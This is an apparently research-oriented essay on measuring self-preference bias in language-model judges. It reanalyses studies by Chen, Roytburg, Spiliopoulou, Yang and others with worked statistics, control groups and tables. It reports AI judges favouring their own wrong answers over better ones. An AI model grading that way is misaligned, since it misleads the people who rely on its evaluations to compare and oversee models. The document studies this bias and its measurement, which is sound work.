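The term (1 − a) × v is unearned credit, the support the judge gives its own answers when they are worse. The term a × (1 − u) is unrecognised merit, the support it fails to give its own answers when they are better.

Suppose a judge's answer is better 70% of the time, and it gives itself 0.9 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong.

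- self-vote rate = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75
- net bias = 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05
- unearned credit = 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12
- unrecognised merit = 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07

The judge gives 40% of its support to its own answer when that answer is wrong, even though its net bias is only 0.05. If it gave its own answer 0.8 instead of 0.9 when right, unrecognised merit would rise to 0.14 and the net bias would fall to −0.02. The judge would then appear slightly biased against its own answers, even though it would support its wrong answers as much as before.

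Net bias can also differ from zero when a judge has no self-preference. Suppose a judge picks the correct answer 80% of the time, whoever wrote it. If its own answer is better in 70% of pairs, its net bias is 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.2 = −0.08. If its own answer is better in 30% of pairs, its net bias is +0.08. Random mistakes pull self-vote rates towards 50%, so strong models appear biased against their own answers and weak models appear biased towards theirs.

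Mahbub and Feng found the reverse on their reading-comprehension questions. DeepSeek-V3 judged itself the winner in 73% of pairs against the other models, but its win rate by the answer key was 66%. The weaker models underestimated themselves. Random mistakes therefore can't explain DeepSeek's result. Unrecognised merit can't be negative, so DeepSeek's net bias of 0.07 means that its unearned credit was at least 0.07. It was wrong in 34% of pairs, so it must have voted for itself in at least 0.07 / 0.34, or 21%, of those pairs.

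The two preferences u and v can also give a rough estimate of the self term b. Suppose the correct answer has the same advantage g in log-odds whoever wrote it. The judge's log-odds of picking its own answer are then g + b when it is right and −g + b when it is wrong. For the judge above, the preferences of 0.9 and 0.4 correspond to log-odds of 2.20 and −0.41. Half their sum gives b = 0.90, and half their difference gives g = 1.30. Without self-preference, the same judge would pick its own answer with probability 0.79 when right and 0.21 when wrong. The estimate depends on g being the same in both cases, which may not hold because a judge's own mistakes may be unusually hard for it to detect.

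### Few mistakes, and hard ones

Better judges make fewer mistakes, so they leave fewer wrong answers to study. When Roytburg and colleagues reran Chen and colleagues' experiment on MATH500, they had 144 incorrect examples for Llama 3.2 3B but only 20 for Qwen2.5 72B. A percentage based on 20 independent yes-or-no verdicts has a margin of error of about 22 points.

Averaging over rivals can make this worse. Qwen2.5 72B's 86% is the mean of seven figures, which are 100% against five rivals, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. A weak rival seldom solves a problem that Qwen gets wrong, so some of the 100% figures probably come from only a few pairs, yet each counts as much as the figure for GPT-4o. Roytburg and colleagues got 54% for the same judge, using its token probabilities instead of its verdicts. Weighting each rival equally would have raised their figure to 65%. Experimenters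 should report W for every rival and check whether pooling the pairs changes the result.

Adding strong rivals helps less than one might expect. If a judge and a rival each solve 90% of problems and their errors are independent, the rival alone is right on 9% of questions, or 45 out of 500. If the rival also fails half of the questions that the judge fails, that number drops to 25. Strong models tend to fail on the same questions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which the larger, more accurate ones had more correlated errors.

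A strong model's remaining mistakes come mostly from the hardest questions, where any judge would struggle to spot the fault, while a weak model also fails easy ones. Their harmful propensities are therefore measured on different questions, and this difference alone could make stronger models look more prone to favor their own wrong answers.

Lu and colleagues found that mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles were easier to verify, relative to how hard they were to solve, than questions that depend on factual knowledge. A judge can check a finished Sudoku grid row by row even if it couldn't have solved the puzzle, but a judge that lacks the fact needed to answer a question also lacks it when grading the answer. A high harmful propensity on factual questions may therefore reflect missing knowledge more than a preference for its own text.

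### What an answer key leaves out

An answer key covers only the final answer, so a model can be marked right after guessing or reasoning badly. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. Mahbub and Feng told their judges to consider both the reasoning and the chosen option, but the key covered only the option. A judge that rejected a lucky guess for its nonsensical reasoning would be marked wrong. If a strong model explains its wrong answers better than a weak rival explains its right ones, some of the "harmful" self-votes may be a response to better writing.

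A program can pass every test and still be slow, unreadable, or wrong on an input that nobody tested. MBPP+ extends the older MBPP benchmark with more demanding tests that catch more of these errors. In a self-preference experiment, it helps to ask the judge only about correctness, so that its judgments and the test results measure the same thing.

### Newer judges

Chen and colleagues' judges date from 2024 and are now far behind the best models. No one seems to have rerun their experiment with models released in 2026. The closest replacement is Pombal and colleagues' study, which used 12 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 235B. They used two sets of requirements that a program can check: instructions such as "no commas" from the IFEval benchmark, and 5,685 unit tests for 177 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The judge checked one requirement at a time.

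On the programming problems, the ratio of wrongly passed failures, a judge's own against unrelated models', was clearly above 1 for most judges:

| Judge | Programming tests | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 1.47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.97 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 1.30 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 should be interpreted carefully because its denominator is small. GPT-5 judged 97% of the programming tests correctly, so it seldom passed other models' failures. A judge that passes 20% of its own failed tests and 1% of other models' has a ratio of 20, while one that passes 60% and 40% has a ratio of only 1.5, though the gap in percentage points is about the same. The interval around GPT-5's figure, 17 to 25, is also probably too narrow, because Pombal and colleagues treated every test verdict as a separate observation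 even though one bug can make a program fail dozens of tests.

They also checked whether difficulty explained the result, by grouping answers by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 in the two hardest groups, 7 in the next and 0 in the easiest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed between 1.3 and 2.8 in every group. So difficulty explains some of GPT-5's excess, but apparently not most of it.

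A new experiment with current models would need harder problems than MATH500, because these models make too few mistakes on it. It should also use more than one kind of task. Qwen3 235B was the only judge in the table with a ratio below 1 on programming, but on instructions it was one of two judges in the study with a ratio clearly above 1.

If results transfer this poorly between checkable tasks, they may not transfer to open-ended ones. Chen and colleagues expect that they will, because the likely causes of self-preference, such as familiar style, don't depend on the task, and because even an essay contains facts that a judge can check. But a judge's preference for its own style can affect its verdict more when no answer is plainly wrong. Blind tests of 2026 models on open-ended work don't settle the question, since Ansari and colleagues found self-preference in every judge of medical answers,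 while Chae and colleagues found none on average in most judges of story ingredients.

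## Comparing the judge's wrong answers with another model's wrong answers

An answer key can show that a judge voted for its own wrong answer, but not why. Roytburg and colleagues object that a judge that failed a question may also be unable to grade answers to it. They compare it to a student who couldn't solve a problem and then sees it again as multiple choice. The student may guess or pick whichever option looks more convincing. A judge in that position will sometimes choose its own wrong answer, but it might also have chosen the same wrong answer if another model had written it.

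Harmful self-preference can appear only on questions the judge got wrong, so the objection applies to all the evidence for it. A judge that chose at random on those questions would have a harmful propensity of 50%, whichever model wrote the answers.

### Replacing the judge's answer

The remedy is a control group, which Roytburg and colleagues call the Evaluator Quality Baseline. It works as follows:

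1. Take a question on which the judge's answer is worse than a rival's.
2. Record the probability the judge gives to its own answer against the rival's, averaged over both orders.
3. Find other models whose answers to that question also lost to that rival. These are the stand-in answers.
4. Show the judge each stand-in against the same rival's answer, record the probabilities in the same way, and average them if there are several stand-ins.
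5. Subtract the support for the stand-ins from the support for the judge's own answer.

Suppose a judge fails six mathematics problems that a rival solves. On the first, it gives its own answer a probability of 0.70 when that answer comes first and 0.54 when it comes second, an average of 0.62. Two other models also failed the problem, and the judge gives their answers 0.58 and 0.50 against the same rival, an average of 0.54. The difference is 0.08. The other five problems might come out like this:

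| Problem | Own wrong answer | Stand-ins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mean | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

Without the control, an experimenter would report that the judge gives 57% of its support to its own wrong answers. The control shows that other models' wrong answers also get 47 of those 57 points, leaving an excess of 10 points.

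A paired t-test then checks whether the excess could be chance:

t = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √N)

Here the standard deviation is 0.101, so the standard error is 0.101 / √6 = 0.041 and t is 2.4. With six problems, that gives a one-sided p-value of 0.03. If the experimenter ignored the pairing and compared the two columns as separate groups, the standard error would be 0.139, more than three times as large, because support varies much more from problem to problem than between two wrong answers to the same problem.

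With position averaged out, the judge's log-odds of choosing its own answer are d + b, and its log-odds of choosing the stand-in are d. The difference is b if the stand-in is exactly as bad as the answer it replaces.

### Four earlier studies rerun

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to 37,448 pairs of answers, using 16 models. They took mathematics, MMLU and programming tasks from Chen and colleagues, news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues, and reading-comprehension questions from Mahbub and Feng. Chen, Wang and colleagues' experiment supplied translation tasks, questions that test truthfulness, and everyday instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. Where there was no answer key, Roytburg and colleagues used other models' verdicts to decide which answer was worse.

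The results fill 54 rows, one for each combination of judge and dataset. These six show how much they vary (support in percent, excess in percentage points):

| Judge and dataset | Examples | Own worse answer | Stand-ins | Excess | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, MATH500 | 20 | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 | 0.0004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 58 | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 | < 0.0001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 145 | 35.5 | 35.2 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
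| Qwen2.5 0.5B, AlpacaEval | 1,476 | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, AlpacaEval | 873 | 22.3 | 10.4 | 11.9 | < 0.0001 |
| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 59 | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 | 1.00 |

Llama 3.1 8B picks its own wrong answers and other models' wrong answers equally often, about a third of the time. The smallest Qwen model's choices are, on average, close to random. On AlpacaEval, that model had the highest raw rate of the eight judges, and Qwen2.5 32B had the lowest. After the subtraction, Qwen2.5 32B had the second-highest excess, so an experimenter who chose the judge with the lowest raw rate would have picked one of the most biased.

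Chen and colleagues' finding that larger models show a stronger preference for their own mistakes still holds in part after the control. On MMLU, the excess rises steadily with size within the Qwen2.5 series, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and finally 19.3 for the 72B.

### What the 10% refers to

For each row, Roytburg and colleagues calculated the percentage reduction in the judge's support for its own worse answers after subtracting its support for stand-ins. The average reduction is 89.6%, which leaves the 10.4% in their conclusion. The 89.6% matches a plain average over the 50 rows that don't involve news summaries. Including the news rows would raise it to 93.5%.

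Other descriptions of the same number are misleading. In a lay summary for ICML, Roytburg and colleagues write that the signature of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances. But 28 of the 54 rows in their results still show a statistically significant excess. If no judge had any self-preference, about three rows would show one by chance.

The 10.4% figure is a share of all the support that judges give to their own worse answers, not the size of the bias, and that total depends on how badly they grade. For example, two judges could each favour their own wrong answers by 10 percentage points. If one supports stand-ins 10% of the time and its own answers 20% of the time, half of its measured self-preference remains after the control. If the other supports stand-ins 50% of the time and its own answers 60% of the time, only a sixth remains.

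The excess itself is easier to interpret. Over the 50 rows without news, judges gave their own worse answers 38.8% support on average and the stand-ins 34.0%, a difference of 4.8 points. That corresponds to a b of roughly 0.2, enough to move an even choice from 50% to 55%. For Qwen2.5 72B on MATH500, b is about 0.8, which would move it to 69%. (Both are approximate, since they come from averaged probabilities.)

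Roytburg and colleagues also measured the judges' uncertainty as entropy, which is highest, at 1 bit, when a judge gives both answers a probability of 0.5, and falls to 0 when it is certain. Entropy on the judges' own worse answers and entropy on the stand-ins had a correlation of 0.85. This is consistent with hard questions causing much of the noise, but it is little evidence for or against self-preference, because a judge that gives its own answer a probability of 0.7 and a stand-in 0.3 has the same entropy in both comparisons.

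### When the stand-in is better or worse

The matching ensures only that the judge's answer and the stand-in both lost to the same rival. One may have lost narrowly and the other badly. Suppose a judge has no self-preference, and its log-odds of choosing an answer over the rival's is −0.5 for its own and −1.5 for a clumsier stand-in. It will support its own answer 38% of the time and the stand-in 18%, and the control will report an excess of 20 points. (Ansari and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the answer and changing the judge, though judges may then differ in taste.)

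The news summaries show the opposite error. GPT-4's stand-ins came from Llama 3.1 405B, Hermes 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3, all released well after GPT-4. GPT-5.2 judged that both the stand-ins and GPT-4's own summaries had lost, but the stand-ins may still have been better. That may be why GPT-4 gave them 67% support and its own summaries 49%. The negative excess is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 is biased against itself, or even that it has no self-preference.

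For strong judges, the more likely problem is stand-ins that are too weak. A large model's wrong solution may be well organised and contain only one subtle slip, while a small model's may go wrong from the second line. Any competent judge would find the first more convincing.

Roytburg and colleagues checked for such mismatches in several ways. They first compared each judge's win rate against its rivals with the average win rate of its stand-in models, weighted by how many answers each supplied. The correlation was 0.85 and the two rates were close to equal, so judges were generally not compared with much weaker or stronger models. But the correlation describes whole models rather than the particular answers in the test. Part of it also comes from the tasks and rivals, because a weak rival raises the win rates of both the judge and its stand-ins.

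The other two checks changed the matching rule. One kept only the two stand-in models closest to the judge in overall accuracy, and the other kept only stand-ins with the same wrong final answer as the judge. The table gives the excess averaged across mathematics, MMLU and programming for four of the 11 judges, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Judge | All stand-ins | Two closest in ability | Same wrong answer |
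|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12.8 (1.7) | 7.9 (3.8) | 7.9 (2.5) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 11.6 (1.7) | 3.9 (3.9) | 11.8 (2.4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 (1.8) | 2.1 (3.2) | 13.5 (2.3) |
| Gemma 2 27B | −6.8 (1.8) | 3.2 (3.8) | −4.1 (2.7) |

Four of the 11 judges change sign under at least one rule, according to Roytburg and colleagues' own figures, although they report only two and conclude that the results hold whichever rule they use. The three judges with the largest excess stay positive under every rule. But when the stand-ins are closer in ability, the excess shrinks for all three, and only Qwen2.5 72B's is still clearly above zero. This shrinkage would be expected if weak stand-ins had inflated the excess, but the standard errors are also larger, so it could also be due to chance.

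The first column is also inconsistent with the main results, where Gemma 2 27B's excess was 1.4 points on mathematics, 0.9 on MMLU and 8.4 on programming. Those figures can't average to −6.8. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the checks are better evidence about direction than about size.

### Which wrong answer to use

Requiring the same wrong answer also prevents the judge's agreement with its own conclusion from being counted as self-preference. If the judge and the stand-in both chose option C on a multiple-choice question, the judge's agreement with C favors both responses equally, so any remaining preference must come from differences in reasoning or wording.

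Removing agreement should lower the excess, as it did for Qwen2.5 72B, but the excess tripled for Llama 3.3 70B. The rule also discards every question on which no other model made the same mistake, so the two columns cover different questions, which may explain some of the increase.

Requiring the other model to have made the same mistake as the judge will also tend to select models related to the judge. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to pick the same wrong option if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture.

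Including the judge's relatives in the control is a problem if the judge favors its own family, because the subtraction then removes some of its self-preference along with the noise. If a judge adds 10 points to its own wrong answers and 6 to those of its relatives, a control made up entirely of relatives gives a difference of 4. That figure is right if the question is how much the judge adds for itself alone, but too low for its total self-preference.

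When Roytburg and colleagues excluded same-family stand-ins, the average excess rose from about 2.0 to 2.3 points. Family preference would produce a rise like this, but the change is small. The average could still hide a larger change in a few judges, so it is worth reporting each judge's excess both with and without same-family stand-ins.

### Small cells and a one-sided test

The rows where self-preference looks strongest often have the fewest examples. On MATH500, the four largest Qwen2.5 judges had only 20 to 29 examples each. The p-value for Qwen2.5 72B implies a standard error of about 5 points, so its excess of 20 points could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 30. If the same failed problem appears several times, once for each rival that solved it, the examples aren't independent and the range is wider.

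Splitting such a row by rival gives erratic results. Qwen2.5 72B's excess was 38.8 points against GPT-3.5 and 4.9 against Mistral 7B. The second figure is small partly because the judge gave the stand-ins 94.7% support against Mistral, so the excess could not be more than 5.3 points. The judge gave its own wrong answers 99.6% support, a very large difference of 2.6 in log-odds. Where support is close to 0% or 100%, experimenters should report the excess in log-odds as well as in points, and treat it with caution when it is based on only a few answers.

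The t-test is one-sided. It tests whether the excess is above zero, and a high p-value means only that the data don't show this. Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU has an excess of −12.6 points and a p-value of 1.00, which is easy to misread as proof of no effect. An experimenter who wants to test whether a judge marks its own work down should plan a two-sided test from the start. In the worked example above, this would have doubled the p-value from 0.03 to 0.06. Even a significant negative result could instead mean that the stand-ins were better.

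### Screening out judges that can't grade

Another way to meet the objection is to first test whether a judge can grade, and then measure its bias. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, gave each judge 100 pairs of answers that differed in quality by at least 2.5 points on a ten-point scale. They kept only judges that picked the better answer at least 80% of the time. They then measured how often a judge chose its own answer when the two answers were nearly equal in quality, and subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs that didn't include the judge's own answers.

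Several of the most capable models passed the grading test easily and still showed strong self-preference, so general incompetence can't be the whole explanation. The test doesn't fully answer Roytburg and colleagues' objection, though, because a judge can tell excellent answers from poor ones in general and still be unable to assess answers to the questions it answered incorrectly. The stand-in control tests the judge on those questions.

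### Reasoning before the verdict

If judges favor their own wrong answers because they grade too quickly, letting them reason first should help. Chen and colleagues tested this with five judges under three conditions. In the first, the judge gave its verdict immediately. In the second, the same model reasoned step by step, usually for 100 to 240 tokens on mathematics. In the third, a version of the model trained for long reasoning wrote roughly 800 to 1,500 tokens.

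Harmful self-preference fell with step-by-step reasoning and again with long reasoning, for every judge on all three benchmarks. On mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B went from 56.9% to 19.3% and then 17.0%. Averaged over the five judges, programming showed the largest total drop, from 52% to 32% and then 11%. The second drop is harder to interpret than the first because the long-reasoning judges were different models grading their own answers, which may have contained different mistakes or ones that were easier to spot.

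Reasoning may simply make a judge grade better, in which case the judge would also stop favoring other models' wrong answers. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the step-by-step condition with stand-ins. The table compares the two studies, using averages over the same five judges. Each cell shows the figure without reasoning, then with it.

| | Chen: votes for own wrong answer (%) | Roytburg: support for own wrong answer (%) | Roytburg: excess over stand-ins (points) |
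|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.2 → 29.3 | 37.8 → 36.9 | 2.1 → 8.5 |
| MMLU | 65.9 → 54.1 | 56.3 → 60.2 | 12.8 → 2.7 |
| MBPP+ | 52.2 → 32.0 | 30.9 → 28.7 | 4.8 → 2.1 |

The two studies disagree even before the control is applied. Chen and colleagues found large drops, while Roytburg and colleagues' raw figures hardly changed, and rose on MMLU. They conclude that reasoning helps in some cases but not reliably, and describe self-preference on MMLU as rising.

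The last column supports a different reading of the MMLU results. The excess over stand-ins fell for all five judges on MMLU and for four of the five on programming. On MMLU, reasoning seems to have made the judges favour wrong answers more often in general, but with less preference for their own. On mathematics the excess rose, mainly because of two judges. Qwen2.5 14B's rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points, and Qwen2.5 7B's from 9.4 to 18.9.

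None of these changes comes from a controlled comparison. The MMLU rows contain 450 examples without reasoning and 3,880 with it, so most of the second set has no counterpart in the first. Reasoning also pushes the probability of the final letter towards 0 or 1, which makes each difference noisier. A better test would use the same questions, rivals' answers and stand-ins, and change only whether the judge reasons. It would also need newer judges, since these five reasoned only because they were prompted to.

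## Controlling quality when there is no answer key

Most of the text that judges grade has no answer key. For example, some instructions for cleaning a showerhead are better than others, but a script can't mark them right or wrong. The experimenter still has to estimate the quality gap d. Researchers have done this by subtracting other models' verdicts, adjusting for human ratings, and comparing only answers of about equal quality. Each method relies on an imperfect quality reference, whose errors can look like self-preference.

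### Subtracting a panel's verdict

Chen, Wang and colleagues, who also ran the style-rewriting experiment, had a panel of outside models judge the same pairs as the judge. Their DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" judge) is

DBG score = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer − share in which the panel picks that answer

An impartial panel picks the judge's answer with log-odds d, and the judge picks it with log-odds d + b, so the score is positive whenever b is positive.

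The panel consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and most of the judges were Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models. For each of 500 AlpacaEval instructions, the judge's winner was the answer with the higher token probability, averaged over both answer orders. Token probabilities aren't available for some panel models, so each panel model voted for an answer and the team averaged the votes.

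Subtracting the panel's rate from the judge's can change the sign of a result. Qwen2.5 72B picked its own answers over Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3% of the time. When Llama judged the same pairs, it picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, which makes Qwen look slightly biased toward itself. But the panel picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points and Llama's is +4.5.

To check the panel, human annotators compared answers from Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B on 100 instructions. They preferred the larger model's answer 63% of the time, the panel preferred it 66% of the time, and the two agreed on 74% of the pairs. At these rates they would agree on 54% by chance, so the agreement is only moderate. The larger model's two win rates are still close because disagreements in the two directions mostly cancelled out, and the DBG score uses only the win rate. But the check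 can't show whether the panel favors one developer's models over another's, because both sets of answers came from Llama models.

### What a coin flip scores

A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones can get a high DBG score without any self-preference. If the panel prefers a model's answers 10% of the time and the model judges at random, it picks its own answers 50% of the time and scores +40 points.

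As with an answer key, random mistakes pull the self-vote rate towards 50%. To see by how much, let g be the panel's win rate for the judge's answers, and let r be how often the judge agrees with the panel, whoever wrote the answers. The judge picks its own answer when the panel prefers that answer and the judge agrees, or when the panel prefers the rival and the judge disagrees. Its DBG score is therefore

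g × r + (1 − g)(1 − r) − g = (1 − r)(1 − 2g)

The table gives this score in points for a judge with no self-preference.

| Judge agrees with panel | g = 10% | g = 30% | g = 50% | g = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin flip) | +40 | +20 | 0 | −40 |
| 70% | +24 | +12 | 0 | −24 |
| 90% | +8 | +4 | 0 | −8 |

Chen, Wang and colleagues report a DBG score of 41.7 points for the very small model Qwen2.5 0.5B against Llama 3.1 70B. A judge choosing at random would get the same score if the panel gave the small model 8.3% of the wins. Random choice is a plausible explanation because the model's choices were also close to random in the comparison with stand-in answers.

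Against the same rival, Qwen2.5 14B scored only 2.1 points. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference, but the scores would also fall if larger models were better at grading. Larger models also win more comparisons, which moves g towards 50% and shrinks the effect of any grading mistakes on the score.

The comparison of base models with the assistants trained from them has the same weakness. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a self-preference score of 25.6 points when compared with its assistant version, which scored 0.2. The published win rates imply that the panel gave the base model about 18% of the wins, while the base model gave itself about 44%. A judge that agreed with the panel 60% of the time, regardless of which model wrote the answers, would also give the base model about 44%.

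Random mistakes matter much less when the two models are evenly matched. For example, two models in the study both scored +4.8 points:

- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, picked its own answers over Llama 3.1 70B's 53.8% of the time, and the panel picked them 49.0% of the time.
- Llama 3.1 70B picked its own answers over those of QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, 12.4% of the time, and the panel picked them 7.6% of the time.

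The DeepSeek model's score is better evidence of self-preference than Llama's, even though Llama's difference is nearly three times as large on the log-odds scale (0.54 against 0.19). In the DeepSeek model's place, even a judge that chose at random would have scored only 1 point. Llama's score could come from an impartial judge that disagreed with the panel on 6% of pairs.

It therefore makes sense to choose rivals that the panel rates about as highly as the judge. The experimenter can also measure r on pairs that don't include the judge's own answers, and subtract the points that ordinary mistakes would cause. If the judge and the panel disagree on a quarter of 500 pairs, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a score of 2.1 could easily be due to chance.

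Counting winners instead of averaging probabilities also distorts the score. A judge that gives its own answer a probability of 0.51 on every pair picks itself every time. If the panel splits evenly, the judge scores +50 points for a lean of one percentage point. Another judge might raise an answer's probability from 0.27 to 0.47 because the answer is its own, but still pick the rival and score zero. Chen, Wang and colleagues note that counting winners is a good approximation when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

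For models whose probabilities were unavailable, the team dropped pairs where the judge's verdict reversed when the order of the answers was swapped. This filtering roughly doubles a judge's log-odds. Claude 3.5 Haiku then picked its own answers 96.6% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the panel. Halving its log-odds to correct for the filtering gives 84%, which is below the panel's rate, so this result isn't evidence of self-preference.

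### Adjusting for human ratings

Spiliopoulou and colleagues avoid the coin-flip problem by using regression to estimate how closely each judge's scores follow human ratings. Their model is

score = α + severity + B × rating + γ × own + λ × family + dimension + error

- α is the overall baseline.
- severity allows some judges to mark more harshly than others.
- rating is the average human rating of the answer, and the slope B is how much the judge's score rises for each extra point. Each judge has its own slope.
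- own is 1 when the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ is that judge's self-preference in points.
- family is 1 when another model in the judge's family wrote the answer, so λ is family preference. It is 0 for the judge's own answers, which keeps the two effects apart.
- dimension allows judges and humans to differ by a constant amount on each quality, such as helpfulness or conciseness.
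- error is the remaining variation.

A judge that scores at random has a slope of 0 and, on average, a γ of 0, so incompetence doesn't register as self-preference with this method. Separate slopes also help with judges that give nearly everything the same score, like the two that distorted Chae and colleagues' blind estimate.

Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, giving 5,364 answers. Three trained raters scored each answer on six dimensions, and the same nine models then acted as judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than other models' answers with the same human rating. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models in their families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

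The effects were small, with self-preference around 0.02 and average scores mostly between 0.90 and 1.0, but that is enough to change the order of closely ranked models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The effects also varied by dimension. Llama 3 8B's negative result was largest for faithfulness, which is whether an answer sticks to the information provided. Human raters saw little difference between the models on this dimension, but the Llama judges gave low scores, especially to their own answers.

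### How noisy ratings create self-preference

The regression treats the human rating as the answer's true quality, but raters make errors, and these errors can inflate γ. Let D be the average amount by which the judge's answers are truly better than the others, in rating points. Let L be the reliability of the ratings, which is the share of their variation among one author's answers that reflects true quality. Now take a judge with no self-preference, whose scores rise by B for each point of true quality:

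1. The judge scores its own answers higher by B × D on average, purely on merit.
2. Rating errors average out over many answers, so the average human ratings still differ by D.
3. Within each group of answers, a high rating is partly luck, so an extra rating point predicts only B × L extra points from the judge.
4. The regression therefore attributes B × L × D to quality and the rest to authorship.

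The false self-preference is B × D − B × L × D, or

B(1 − L)D

With B = 1, D = 0.5 and L = 0.6, the judge scores its own answers 0.5 points higher. The regression attributes 0.3 of this to quality and the other 0.2 to self-preference, although the judge has none.

When the judge's answers are worse than the others, D is negative and the judge appears to score its own answers too low. This fits the positive estimates that Spiliopoulou and colleagues found for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the negative one for Llama 3 8B, but it doesn't explain the positive estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. When the team removed the weakest models' answers, the estimates shrank slightly, as they would if a smaller D had reduced the error. Those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained statistically significant.

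The ratings in this study were noisy. The average agreement between raters was 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness, but only about 0.15 for conciseness, logical robustness and faithfulness. Averaging three raters helps. If alpha is roughly the reliability of one rater, the standard formula for the average of n raters is

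L = n × alpha / (1 + (n − 1) × alpha)

For three raters, this gives about 0.54 overall, 0.73 for helpfulness and 0.35 for conciseness. With L = 0.54 and B = 1, a true advantage of just over 0.04 would create a false self-preference of 0.02, the size of the reported effects.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that all three raters agreed 81% of the time, and that alpha can be misleadingly low when most ratings are the same. That is a fair defence of the raters, but it doesn't make their ratings more useful in the regression. If nearly every answer gets top marks, the raters will usually agree, and the few differences that remain may be mostly error.

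More data don't solve the problem, because a larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong value, which makes a false finding more likely. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In a simulation of 120 days, their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.4, only reduced it to 0.33. When the simulation was repeated 10,000 times, the false relationship was statistically significant 92% of the time.

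Westfall and Yarkoni also found that false positives were most common at moderate reliability. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* argues that this apparent peak in bias is an artefact. In a self-preference experiment, each answer's authorship is known exactly and only the quality rating is noisy, so the error grows steadily as L falls.

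One remedy that Westfall and Yarkoni recommend is to repeat the analysis for a range of plausible reliabilities. In the simple case above, the correction is

corrected γ = estimated γ − estimated slope × D × (1 − L) / L

Here D is the observed difference in average ratings. With an estimated γ of 0.30, an estimated slope of 0.6 and D = 0.5, the results are:

| Assumed reliability L | Corrected self-preference |
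|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | −0.15 |

This experiment would support self-preference only if the reliability were above 0.5. The correction matters because Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated bias from a judge's future scores. In the earlier example, that would wrongly take 0.2 points from the scores a fair judge gave its own answers.

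### Matching answers on quality

A third approach is to compare only answers of nearly equal quality, so that d is close to zero. Yang and colleagues did this with 20 models and 100 AlpacaEval questions:

1. Two reference models, GPT-5 (the chat version) and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the team averaged their scores.
2. The team paired the judge's answer to each question with every other model's answer that scored within 0.25 points of it.
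3. The judge saw each pair in both orders. A self-win required it to pick its own answer both times.
4. For a baseline, the judge compared pairs of other models' answers. All three answers (the pair and the judge's own) had to score within 0.25 points of one another. The team designated one answer in each pair as the target and counted how often it won in both orders.
5. The bias score was the self-win rate minus the target's win rate.

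The scores ranged from +0.307 to −0.229. These seven models show the spread:

| Judge | Self-wins | Baseline | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.007 | 0.108 | −0.102 |
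| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

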